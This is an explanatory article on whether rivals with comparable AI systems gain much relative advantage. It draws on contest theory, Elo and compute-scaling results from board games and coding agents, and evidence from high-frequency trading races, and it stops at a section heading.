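# Relative advantage when rivals have comparable AI systems

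## What does it mean for an advantage to be relative?

A relative advantage is the margin by which a competitor's ability exceeds that of its rivals, whereas absolute ability is measured without reference to anyone else. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several companies and countries are building very capable systems at about the same time, and people disagree about how much power any of them would gain from a system its rivals could nearly match.

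Some work has absolute returns. If a doctor learns to recognise a rare disease earlier, the patient recovers sooner, however good the other doctors in town are. But in poker, the money comes from the players, so a player who improves earns more only by taking it from people who play worse. If eight experts all study for another year and then play each other, they will divide the same amount of money as before. Economists call a situation a *contest* when one side's gain depends on outdoing another.

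Most real activities bring both absolute and relative benefits. A good lawyer who drafts a contract that spares both parties trouble provides an absolute benefit, but in court the same lawyer is worth hiring only to the extent that the other side's lawyer is worse. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift cited legal representation and education as goods whose value to their owner depends on how much of them other people have. They also included health, which people want mainly for its own sake but which also helps them compete for jobs, as Tyssedal recounts in *What is a positional good?* (2025).

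The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term *positional goods* in 1976. Tyssedal reads him as meaning scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, such as Old Masters, access to the seashore and leadership jobs. If three attractive posts go to the three best-qualified applicants, and every applicant spends two more years at university, everyone has spent more but there are still only three posts. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, describes a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better, and soon everybody does.

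Biology has a similar idea, the Red Queen hypothesis. In 1973 Leigh Van Valen reported from the fossil record that, within a given group, species are about as likely to die out after a long existence as after a short one. His explanation was that a species' predators, prey and competitors keep adapting too, so its own improvements do not make it safer. He named the hypothesis after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay where she is. This dynamic may be a special case. Vermeij and Roopnarine (2013), in *Reining in the Red Queen*, worked through a simple evolutionary game with three species and found that all three kept adapting in only a small minority of outcomes. They also pointed out that species that cooperate can enlarge the pool of resources. When the pool grows, one species can gain without another losing.

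### Measuring a lead

Chess players measure relative ability with Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *D* points, the stronger player's expected score per game (the chance of winning plus half the chance of a draw) is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

In the Elo rating system, a player's expected score depends only on the difference between the two players' ratings. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives odds of ten to one. If two equal players each gain 500 points, they still expect to split their games evenly, but each would expect to score about 95% against an opponent still at their old rating. Improvement therefore raises a player's expected score only against opponents who improve less.

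*Arbitrage* in finance is the standard example of an advantage that depends on rivals. It means buying an asset where it is cheap and selling an equivalent one where it is expensive. These trades push the two prices together, so the profit goes to whoever notices the difference first.

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, and people often use the word for the hardware as well. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. The term is relative. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by its capabilities, sets no fixed threshold of size or compute, and notes that the boundary moves as the technology progresses. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an *open-weight model* as one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in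 training. Open-weight models are one route of *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from its first users to their rivals.

Frontier models in December 2026 write excellent software and outperform most people at a wide range of intellectual work. The economist Noah Smith, on the blog Noahpinion, lists some of their results in mathematics: one model disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian Conjecture, another result settled an important question in quantum cryptography, and the best models now solve Paul Erdős's open problems almost routinely. Smith also observes that productivity growth has been no more than decent and that most people's daily lives have changed little.

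### The sceptical argument and the reply to it

An *intelligence explosion* is a hypothetical process in which AI improves AI, faster and faster, until it far exceeds human ability. Many people who expect one also expect whoever owns the resulting system to become enormously powerful. Sceptics can grant the explosion and still resist that inference:

1. People and organisations gain power largely through contests, in which they outbid, outvote or outfight somebody else.
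2. What a competitor gains from a contest depends on the gap between its ability and its rivals' ability, whatever level the two have reached.
3. Capable AI spreads to rivals before long.
4. So AI can become far more capable without bringing its owners power in proportion.

All of the premises can be disputed. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubts that power comes from contests of intelligence at all. Patel thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from games such as Go and Diplomacy, which reward strategic reasoning in isolation. On this view, real-world power comes mostly from the authority and trust that get large numbers of people to cooperate; physicists, for example, do not run the world. If Patel is right, AI could do only so much for its owner, even if no rival had any. But Patel also expects automated firms to outcompete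 everybody else in ordinary commerce, which is full of contests.

Someone who uses AI to find a cure for a disease has produced an absolute benefit and may grow rich from it without defeating anybody. But a large profit still depends on relative advantage, because it lasts only while competitors cannot make the cure.

*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) puts the second premise into an economic model. In a standard growth model, a competitor's investment does not affect what a machine can produce, but in this one a firm's AI loses value whenever another firm's AI improves, even if the first firm's AI has not changed. This is an assumption, not a finding, so the model shows what follows if the premise is true but provides no evidence for it.

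There is more evidence for the third premise. Studies cited in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found that developers of smaller and cheaper open-weight models have reproduced the abilities of expensive proprietary ones after a short delay, often of less than a year. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compared each developer's new models with the ones they replaced and found that developers tend to improve most in the skills where they lag. This catch-up was more closely related to the developer's own weakness than to the strength of the best rival, and the analysis could not identify its cause. The finding is therefore evidence that abilities converge, which is weaker than evidence that laggards copy leaders.

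The opposing view accepts that the gap between rivals is what matters, but holds that a small gap can have large effects. A small lead may be enough to win. If a government gives a contract to whichever model scores highest, the runner-up gets nothing, however close it came. The extreme version concerns what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), advocates of a race to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks) seem to suppose that at some level of capability, AI gives a decisive advantage over anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level below. The paper argues that very advanced AI might well overwhelm an opponent who had only today's systems but fail to overwhelm one who was slightly behind. One reason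 it mentions is the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones.

The other reason is that a lead may grow. If AI does much of the work of building its successor, whoever has the better AI also improves faster. Diffusion narrows the lead as the follower learns from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a follower that does its own research and also closes a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month through diffusion. As an illustration, suppose the leader's research adds one more point of capability per month than the follower's does, and diffusion closes a tenth of the gap per month. The gap then settles at ten points, where diffusion removes one point a month, as much as the leader's research edge adds. If that edge doubles to two points a month, the gap settles at twenty. In this simple case diffusion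 limits the lead but doesn't eliminate it, and if the research edge keeps growing, the lead does too.

The model also separates the *capability gap* from the *calendar lag*, the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. When progress is fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability.

The premise that the gap between rivals determines the reward depends first on a mathematical question, which is how much of a contest a small lead wins. The premise can also be tested against two bodies of evidence: what happened to traders' advantages when their rivals automated, and whether the better system still wins when both sides of a game or negotiation use strong AI. The argument also assumes that AI spreads to rivals, which raises the questions of how quickly they catch up with the leading developers and what still separates firms that can all buy the same AI.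 The reply to the sceptics depends on whether a small lead can grow into dominance. The most hopeful application of the sceptics' conclusion is that people with their own AI could hold off a more capable AI, but in that case the gap may not be small.

### Three meanings of "flattening"

People who say that competition will even out the advantages of AI may mean that rivals will have equal chances of winning, that they will be equally able, or that profits will vanish. One of these often happens without the others.

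Rivals can have equal chances of winning even when their abilities differ. A careful child draws with a supercomputer at noughts and crosses because the game has a *ceiling*, a level of play beyond which more ability cannot change the result. Rivals with equal chances can also both make large profits, as when two equally good barristers charge very high fees. In markets, however, comparable ability among rivals usually erodes profits. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (2026) models an investor for whom extra computing power is worth something only if it reveals information that the price and the investor's other information do not already show. In the paper's worked example, the benefit of an upgrade falls by more than half, from 0.0233 to 0.0102 of the model's monetary units, as advanced AI becomes widespread among traders.

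Equal ability turns out to depend on how one measures ability. Fogelson and colleagues compare a frontier developer, who spends exponentially more on compute each year, with a "meek" one whose budget never grows. Both benefit from better chips and better algorithms, so the effective compute of both rises exponentially, the frontier developer's at the faster rate. Write $P(C)$ for performance with compute $C$, let both start from $C_0$, and let their compute grow by factors of $b$ and $a$ a year, with $b > a > 1$. The authors call a measure of performance meek if, for every such pair of growth rates,

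$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \left[ P(b^t C_0) - P(a^t C_0) \right] = 0$$

Any measure with an upper limit, such as a score out of 100, passes this test, because both developers approach the limit and the frontier developer just gets close to it first. Given a mild condition on the shape of its growth, a measure without an upper limit passes only if it grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

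The same ability can often be measured in two ways, with two models nearly equal on one measure and far apart on the other. Suppose one model gets 99% of the steps in a task right and another gets 99.9% right. An engineer who checks the work after every step will hardly notice the difference. But if the engineer wants the model to work alone with an even chance of finishing without a mistake, the first model can do about 69 steps and the second about 693, ten times as many. The better model also takes much more compute to train, since Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes roughly ninety times as much.

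The result concerns the long run, and the paper predicts that gaps on many measures will widen before they narrow. It also assumes that at least some progress in hardware or algorithms reaches everyone. Even as scores on a bounded measure converge, the frontier model is always slightly ahead, so its developer wins every contest in which the top scorer always takes the prize. Rewards can therefore remain as unequal as possible even when abilities are almost equal. Chance reduces this inequality, since a slight advantage in ability rarely guarantees a win.

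### Diminishing returns without any rivals

The sceptical argument is easy to confuse with the claim that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. The AI researcher François Chollet made this conjecture in March 2026, in posts that Smith quotes on Noahpinion. Chollet regards intelligence as "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound", and compares improving it to making a ball rounder, which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly a sphere. Smith had raised a similar possibility a year earlier, suggesting that AI will surpass the mathematician Terence Tao at mathematics but may never be much better than a thoughtful person at deciding where to get lunch.

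If Chollet is right, even an AI with no competitors would soon run out of useful intelligence to gain. The argument from relative advantage would hold even if intelligence could rise forever, as long as rivals' intelligence rose too. A limit would still strengthen the case for scepticism about the leader's power by giving followers time to catch up, although the leader's small remaining advantage could matter in a winner-takes-all contest.

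The bound seems more plausible in some fields than in others. The recent results in mathematics make a nearby limit there hard to believe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Smith also quotes, place the limit in areas where chance causes most human errors. They predict, for instance, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections.

Smith replies that AI could transform the economy even if no single system became much cleverer than a person. Computers can hold far more data in view than people can, so they may find patterns too diffuse for any human to grasp. AI could also record the many small tricks that a firm's employees use but can't explain, such as those behind the mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for chipmaking machines. This would let lagging firms catch up with leading ones, another form of diffusion that supports the sceptics' case.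 Smith's remaining point supports their opponents. More compute runs more copies of a system, so if two owners have equally intelligent systems, the one with ten times the compute has roughly ten times the workforce.

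## How much of a contest does a small lead win?

How much a given gap between rivals is worth depends on the *contest success function*, a formula that turns the rivals' abilities or efforts into each one's chance of winning. Economists mostly use one of two formulas, which can predict opposite results when everybody improves.

### The ratio form and the difference form

The economist Gordon Tullock used the *ratio form* in 1980 to describe lobbyists competing for a political favour. If the rivals' abilities are *x* and *y*, the first rival's chance of winning is

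$$p = \frac{x^r}{x^r + y^r}$$

The exponent *r* measures *decisiveness*, which is how strongly a given lead raises the chance of winning. At *r* = 0, ability makes no difference and each side is equally likely to win. At *r* = 1, a rival with twice the ability has odds of two to one. As *r* rises, the stronger side wins more often, and in the limit it always wins. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2013), in *Contest functions*, describe *r* as a measure of noise. Each side's performance depends on both effort and luck, and when *r* is low, luck mostly decides the outcome.

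Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, argued that economists had overlooked an equally good alternative, the *difference form*:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-k(x - y)}}$$

Here *k* has the same function as *r*. The Elo formula is a difference form in which *x* and *y* are ratings and *k* is about 0.0058. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* uses the same kind of contest to model rivalry among AI developers.

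In the ratio form, only proportions matter, so 12 soldiers against 10 have the same chance as 12,000 against 10,000. In the difference form, only the margin matters, so 12,000 against 10,000 is a far more lopsided fight. Corchón's *The theory of contests* points out a practical drawback of the usual difference forms: counting spending in cents instead of dollars changes the odds, unless *k* changes too. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) constructs a family of difference forms that can avoid this problem.

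The two formulas also differ in how they treat a side that makes no effort. In the ratio form, it loses everything to an opponent who makes any effort at all, while in the difference form it keeps some chance of winning, or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer therefore thought the ratio form suited an idealised battle on open ground, with full information and weapons that never lose their effectiveness. He thought the difference form suited a war in which the losers have places to hide, information is poor and the victors get tired.

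Hirshleifer's other argument was about when extra effort helps most. In the difference form, it helps most when the two sides are level, which fits the military experience that going from slightly fewer troops than the enemy to slightly more is an enormous gain. In the ratio form, it helps most while the side making the effort is still behind. Hirshleifer cited T. N. Dupuy's curves for battles between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, which are steepest close to equality. Dupuy attributed their small displacement from equality to the greater effectiveness of German units.

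Both formulas assume that the relative odds of any two contestants do not depend on a third, which is not always true. This is the key axiom in the derivations of both formulas in *Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996). Corchón gives a counterexample from a sports league. Team 1 always beats Team 2, but Team 3 is erratic, and half the time it takes enough points off Team 1 for Team 2 to win the title. Teams 1 and 2 therefore win the league equally often. If Team 3 drops out, Team 1 wins every time. So a calculation about two AI developers may mislead if a third can set back one of them but not the other.

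### When both sides get the same AI

Suppose two rivals have abilities of 120 and 100, and both acquire the same AI. It might multiply each rival's ability by ten or add 900 to it. The table shows the stronger rival's chance of winning, with *r* = 1 in the ratio form and *k* = 0.01 in the difference form.

| | Abilities | Ratio form | Difference form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 120 and 100 | 54.5% | 55% |
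| AI multiplies both by ten | 1,200 and 1,000 | 54.5% | 88% |
| AI adds 900 to both | 1,020 and 1,000 | 50.5% | 55% |

Suppose two law firms use the same AI. If it multiplies ability, for example by letting every lawyer get through ten times as many documents, the firm with more or better lawyers keeps its proportional lead. If it works alone and adds the same large amount of work to each firm's output, the lawyers' contribution becomes a small part of the total. The sceptics' case is strongest when AI adds equally to both sides of a ratio contest, since the old lead then almost disappears. Their opponents can point to a difference contest in which AI multiplies ability, which turns a slight favourite into a strong one even though both sides bought the same product.

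The two forms are less opposed than they look in the table, because, as Jia and colleagues note, the difference form is equivalent to the ratio form after a logarithmic transformation. Elo ratings are an example, because a player's rating is a logarithm of playing strength. If AI multiplies two players' strength by ten, each rating rises by 400 points and the odds between them stay the same. If AI somehow multiplied the ratings by ten, a 20-point lead would become a 200-point lead.

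We therefore can't infer anything about the odds from a claim such as "AI will make both sides ten times more capable" without knowing how capability is measured. Fogelson and colleagues found the same difficulty in comparing frontier models with cheap ones. The useful question is whether AI multiplies both sides' capability by the same factor, measured on the scale where the ratio between the two sides determines the odds.

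Under either formula, a lead stops mattering once both rivals reach a ceiling on useful ability. If ability above 1,000 makes no difference, then after AI multiplies both abilities by ten, each rival has an effective ability of 1,000 and wins half the time.

All this assumes that the two sides are doing the same thing. When their tasks differ, as they do for attackers and defenders of computer systems, equal AI can still change the odds. *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) uses a ratio-form contest in which the attacker's AI strengthens the attack and also makes the defender's AI less effective, for instance by learning to evade whatever the defender is good at detecting. Suppose attack and defence each start with a strength of one unit. If AI triples the strength of the attack and adds two units to the defence, both sides have three units and the attacker still succeeds half the time.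 But if the attacker's AI also halves what the defender's AI contributes, the attacker has three units against two and succeeds 60% of the time.

### What rivals spend when effort gets cheaper

Rivals also choose how much effort to make, and AI changes the price of effort. Take the ratio form with *r* = 1, a prize worth *V*, and a cost of *c* for each unit of effort. The first rival's expected profit is

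$$\frac{x}{x+y}V - cx$$

It pays to add effort until the last unit earns exactly what it costs. For the two rivals this gives

$$\frac{y}{(x+y)^2}V = c \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{x}{(x+y)^2}V = c$$

Both equations can hold only if *x* = *y*. Putting that into either one gives *cx* = *V*/4. Each rival spends a quarter of the prize's value, wins half the time and makes an expected profit of *V*/4.

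The cost of effort doesn't affect how much the rivals spend. In a lawsuit over $1 million, each side would spend $250,000. If AI halves the cost of legal research for both, each side does twice as much research, still spends $250,000 and still has an even chance of winning. This is a pure Red Queen's race, and only people outside the contest can gain, if the extra research is useful to them.

The result is very different if only one side's costs fall. With costs of $c_1$ and $c_2$, the same steps give $x/y = c_2/c_1$, so a rival who pays half as much per unit of effort makes twice as much effort and wins two thirds of the time. Both still spend the same amount, now 2*V*/9 each. The lower-cost rival nets 2*V*/3 − 2*V*/9 = 4*V*/9, which is four times the other's profit of *V*/3 − 2*V*/9 = *V*/9.

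At *r* = 1, each rival's profit equals $p^2V$, so profits are more unequal than chances of winning. The effect is modest for a small lead. A rival who gets 10% more effort for the same money wins 52.4% of the time and makes 21% more profit than the other.

Rivals spend more when a contest is more decisive. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) gives the spending of two equal rivals as *rV*/4 each, for any *r* up to 2, where *r* measures how decisive the contest is and *V* is the value of the prize. At *r* = 2, the rivals together spend the whole prize. Above 2, no fixed level of spending is stable because each rival would want to change its own, so they must vary their spending unpredictably.

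Baye and colleagues compared the theory with a laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt, whose subjects competed in pairs for $8. At *r* = 1 the theory predicts that each subject will spend $2, and they spent $2.24 on average. At *r* = 3 they spent $3.34 each, so each pair spent 84% of the prize. Millner and Pratt had expected $6 each, or $12 per pair for an $8 prize, but Baye and colleagues showed that this figure came from applying the theory's formula outside the range where it holds.

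When there are more rivals, they also spend more of the prize competing for it. Corchón's formulas imply that with *n* equal rivals and *r* = 1, each makes a profit of $V/n^2$. Ten equally capable firms would together spend 90% of the prize, and each would keep 1% of it as profit. So if AI spreads widely enough to bring in more competitors, it can greatly reduce profits without making any firm less capable.

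The result that cheaper effort changes nothing depends on the ratio form. In the difference form, two sides may make no effort and share the prize peacefully. Hirshleifer gives an example with *k* = 0.04 and *V* = 100. Starting from no effort by either side, the first unit raises a side's chance by *k*/4, or one percentage point, which is worth 1. If a unit of effort costs 1, neither side has a reason to start. If AI cuts the cost to 0.5, the first unit is worth twice its cost and the peace breaks down. Cheap AI could therefore start expensive contests that nobody previously thought worth entering.

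### Hex: a controlled test

The formulas do not determine *r*, which is hard to estimate in most real contests because the rivals differ in many ways at once. Board games played by AI come close to a controlled experiment. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and the first to connect their own two sides wins.

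Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, an algorithm that learns a game entirely by playing against itself. The neural networks ranged from one layer with a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the models during training. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, with each side moving first in half of them, and Jones calculated Elo ratings from the results.

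Jones then looked for the best player that could be trained at each level of compute. At the lowest levels, these players did no better than random. Beyond that, their ratings rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, on every size of board, until they reached perfect play. Jones's rule of thumb is that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games.

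A simple model gives the same figure. Each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 200 numbers and the other 100, each of the 300 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins two thirds of the time. This is the ratio form with *r* = 1. Jones, who credits the idea to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, suggests that Hex players may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional in size to their compute, but says the match could be a coincidence.

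Economists had found the same formula in models of research. Jia and colleagues describe one by Baye and Hoppe in which firms pay for independent experiments and the firm with the best idea wins the patent. This is also a ratio contest with *r* = 1. But in all these cases both sides draw from the same pool of possible ideas, so an AI with better ideas on average, not just more of them, could win more often than the formula predicts.

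Elo ratings would mislead if the players beat each other in a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Jones checked for this by rating every snapshot only on its games against a single top player. The results were noisier but had the same shape, with a slope of about 600 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

On every board, the models improved with more compute until they played perfectly. Jones confirmed this by testing the best models against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and they reliably held it to an even score. Extra compute doesn't help once play is perfect, so a rival who gets there later catches up completely. Reaching perfect play on the 9×9 board took a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card, but each step up in board size multiplied the compute needed by about seven. Perfect play therefore takes over 100,000 times as much compute on the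 9×9 board as on the 3×3 board, and in a hard enough game no rival would reach it. Computer chess complicates this, because strong programs can draw without playing perfectly.

Jones also found that a weaker model could make up for having less training by searching more moves ahead. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needed about fifteen times more compute during play to perform equally well. A rival with a worse model but plenty of hardware may therefore still perform as well as its opponent.

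### Other games and language models

An extra 400 Elo points multiply the odds of winning by ten. If ten times the compute brings 500 points, as Jones's slope implies, it multiplies the odds by $10^{500/400}$. The odds are therefore the ratio of the two players' compute raised to the power *r* = 1.25. At that value, a player with twice the compute wins about 70% of games, slightly more than the two thirds in Jones's rule of thumb.

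Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, made this connection explicit and ran similar experiments with AlphaZero on Connect Four and Pentago, a five-in-a-row game on a board whose quarters rotate. They rated 1,326 players of Connect Four and 714 of Pentago. In both games the ratings again rose in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, up to optimal play. But the exponent was only 0.55, less than half the figure for Hex. Neumann and Gros could not explain the gap, but they suggest that it may come from the games themselves, or from the networks, since Jones had varied the number of layers and they had not.

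The next table shows what these exponents imply for a player with more training compute than its opponent, as long as both are below the ceiling.

| | 10% more compute | Twice the compute | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago (*r* = 0.55) | 51.3% | 59.4% | 78.0% |
| Random-number model (*r* = 1) | 52.4% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| Hex (*r* = 1.25) | 53.0% | 70.4% | 94.7% |

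A 10% lead doesn't help much in a single game of any of these. In Connect Four, even a side with a tenfold lead loses more than a fifth of the time. If real contests between AI systems resemble these games, the sceptics are right about any single encounter between near-equals.

More recent work extends the pattern beyond board games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) took AI agents that learn tasks alone, turned their results into simulated two-player games to rate them, and fitted Elo as a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. For language models, the closest test concerns compute used while working on a problem, not during training. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) first proved a general version of the random-number result. If someone keeps the best of *n* independent attempts at a task and a rival does the same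 with *m* attempts, the difference in their Elo ratings is exactly 400 log₁₀(*n*/*m*), whatever the task, provided there are no ties.

Liu and colleagues then measured whether AI agents do better than this. They gave four coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, fourteen open-ended problems in areas such as algorithm design and machine-learning research. Each agent had five sessions per problem, with up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes) per session. The researchers compared each agent's best solution at one token budget with its best solution at another budget in a different session.

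At small budgets, several agents gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens, so their earlier work made their later work more productive. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than 400 on the pooled results. In the ratio form, *r* began above 1 for those several agents and fell below it. A rival with twice the tokens would therefore gain a smaller edge as both budgets grew. The strongest human entrants in past programming contests improved faster and faster over several days and eventually overtook the agents. This suggests that the agents' gains shrink because of how they work, not from a lack of room to improve on the problems.

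How a competitor uses its compute can also matter more than a moderate lead in how much it has. On a shape-packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens among three sessions, which beat a single long session by 264 Elo points. That is about as much as repeated sampling would gain from 4.6 times the budget.

Because playing strength rises with the logarithm of compute, a developer whose compute grows faster keeps its lead over the long run. Fogelson and colleagues count game performance among the measures for which this is true. Suppose the leader's compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's fivefold. With Jones's slope, the gap widens by about 150 Elo points a year, and after three years the leader would win about 93% of games, even though both had improved enormously. The gap would stop widening only if performance reached a ceiling or the follower's spending caught up.

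### A small lead over many games

Most competitors meet more than once, and repetition makes a small lead far more valuable. With *r* = 1.25, a player with 10% more compute wins 53% of single games. If the prize goes to whoever wins the most games in a series, that player's chance of winning it rises to 58% in a best-of-11 series, 73% in a best-of-101 and about 97% in a best-of-1,001.

A small lead counts for more in a long series because luck matters less over many games. In 1,001 games the stronger player wins about 530 on average, and chance typically shifts that total by about 16. The stronger player loses the series only if it wins 500 games or fewer, a shortfall nearly twice the typical shift. The series is as decisive as a single contest with an exponent of about 37.

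Each time the lead halves, the number of games needed roughly quadruples, so a player with only 1% more compute would need about 90,000 games to reach the same 97%.

The calculation depends on there being a single prize for the whole series. If every game has its own equal prize, the player with 10% more compute collects about 53% of the money, however many games there are. More games make that share more predictable, but they don't increase it unless the player reinvests its winnings in a larger lead.

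The games must also be independent. If the stronger system has one blind spot that its opponent can exploit every time, a thousand games test it no better than one. And the lead has to last the whole series, which it won't if the rival upgrades halfway through. A trading firm can meet its rivals thousands of times before any of them changes its software, but a country may fight only one major war in a generation.

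## What happened to traders' advantages when their rivals automated?

Trading is a good test of the sceptics' argument because firms automated it decades ago and exchanges keep detailed records. As traders competed to react first, opportunities came to last less than a tenth as long, but each one stayed about as profitable for traders still fast enough to catch it. Traders also competed to find profitable strategies, and there the returns themselves shrank as more traders used the same ideas.

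### A race between Chicago and New York

Two heavily traded products follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One is a futures contract (an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date), which trades in Chicago. The other is a fund whose shares trade in New York. Over an hour or a minute their prices move together almost perfectly. Over a thousandth of a second they hardly do so at all, because nothing makes two separate exchanges change their prices at the same instant. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied the profits that a fast trader can make from the delay. The trade works like this:

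1. News or a large order pushes up the price of the futures in Chicago.
2. For a few milliseconds, somebody in New York is still offering to sell the fund at the old price.
3. A fast trader buys the fund at the old price and sells the futures at the new one.
4. The fund's price catches up, and the trader closes both positions at a profit.

The seller with the outdated offer sees the same jump in Chicago and tries to withdraw the offer. But the exchange handles messages one at a time in order of arrival, so the seller has to beat every trader trying to buy. Economists call the trade *latency arbitrage*. The profit goes to whoever reacts first to public information.

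On 9 August 2011, for example, the futures jumped by about 2.5 index points before the fund's price reacted. Most gaps are far smaller. After trading costs of about 0.175 points for both markets combined, the average opportunity left a profit of 0.09 points. Budish and colleagues had data for one New York exchange, where they found about 900 opportunities a day, worth $92 each on average. Scaling up to all the exchanges where the fund trades gave a total of roughly $75 million a year.

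Budish and colleagues found that the median duration of an opportunity in this trade fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011. The median profit stayed at about 0.08 index points, apart from a rise during the 2008 financial crisis. Romero (2015) summarizes the published version of the study in *The Need for (Trading) Speed* and contrasts this result with the textbook theory, in which competition makes prices converge and the profit disappears.

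A firm that consistently took 50 milliseconds to react from 2005 to 2011 could have caught most opportunities at the start of that period but essentially none by the end. Its income from this trade would have fallen to almost nothing because its rivals had improved.

The profit per opportunity held up because it depends on how far one price jumps before the other follows, and faster traders don't make the jumps smaller. The number of opportunities also had little to do with competition. It rose and fell with market volatility, which explained 88% of the day-to-day variation. These trends come from a single pair of products, and the researchers left out opportunities worth less than 0.05 points, so an increase in tiny ones would not have lowered the median profit. Still, the mechanism gives good reason to expect profit per opportunity to hold up as traders get faster.

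Trading firms had to pay for their speed, so the winners didn't necessarily grow rich even though the prize for being fastest held steady. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York at an estimated cost of $300 million. It cut the round-trip time for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. Romero cites some reports that trading firms paid as much as $300,000 a month to use it. By 2013 microwave links had cut the time to 8.5 milliseconds and the cable was obsolete. In Budish and colleagues' model, all the firms would be better off if none of them invested in speed, but each has a reason to invest. Ordinary investors end up paying, because anyone who offers to trade must charge a little more to cover the risk of being too slow to withdraw the offer.

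Exchanges and regulators could change how much a tiny speed lead is worth by changing the trading rules. Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for, say, one second and then execute them together at a single price. A trader who is one millisecond faster would benefit only from news that arrives in the last millisecond of each second, so the lead would be worth about a thousandth as much. Traders who saw the same news in time would have to compete by offering better prices.

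### Six firms in London

Ordinary market records show who won these races but not who lost, because they omit orders that arrived too late. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used a fuller record. Britain's financial regulator required the London Stock Exchange to hand over every message it had exchanged with traders, including those from failed attempts. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015 and covered all the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London.

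Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when the messages met four conditions:

- At least two participants acted on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market.
- Either all of them were trying to trade at that price, or some were trying to trade while others tried to cancel their offers.
- At least one succeeded and at least one failed.
- The messages arrived so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first.

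The last condition used the time the exchange needed to process the first message plus 29 microseconds (millionths of a second), the fastest reaction observed, with the total capped at 500 microseconds.

A share in the FTSE 100, which covers the hundred largest companies, had 537 races on an average day, or about one a minute. The median gap between the first success and the first failure was 46 microseconds, and the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds. Small random delays inside the exchange's equipment sometimes decided the result, and in about 4% of races the first failed message had arrived before the first successful one. Races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for about 22% of the value traded.

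Six firms won 82% of the races and were the first losers in about 85%. The most successful firm won 21% of races and was the first loser in another 18%. The runner-up won 18% and was the first loser in 27%. None of the leading firms came close to winning every race, as the sceptics would expect of near-equals. But the participants that hadn't kept up with these six won only 18% of races between them.

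On balance, money moved from slower participants to the fastest few. Participants outside the top six supplied 58% of the offers taken in races but did only 20% of the taking. This concentration doesn't show how many firms tried to keep up and failed, because many participants, such as pension funds, have no wish to race.

The average race was worth about £2, and about a fifth of races had lost money one second later. But there were so many races that Aquilina and colleagues put the total at £60 million a year in Britain. Assuming that other exchanges resemble London, they estimated about $5 billion a year for the world's stock markets, with a range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mainly on how far apart two messages can be and still count as a race. They also calculated that a market design without these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

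Neither of these studies tested whether getting faster makes a particular firm more profitable. The closest evidence comes from a 2019 paper by Matthew Baron and three co-authors, which compared high-frequency trading firms in Sweden. Relatively faster firms earned significantly more, as Aquilina and colleagues note. Baron and his co-authors also found that trading improved at firms that moved up the speed ranking after upgrading the equipment they kept beside the exchange's computers. Comparing the same firm before and after an upgrade comes closer to causal evidence than comparing different firms, although a firm may choose to upgrade when it expects to do well anyway.

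### A strategy that too many funds shared

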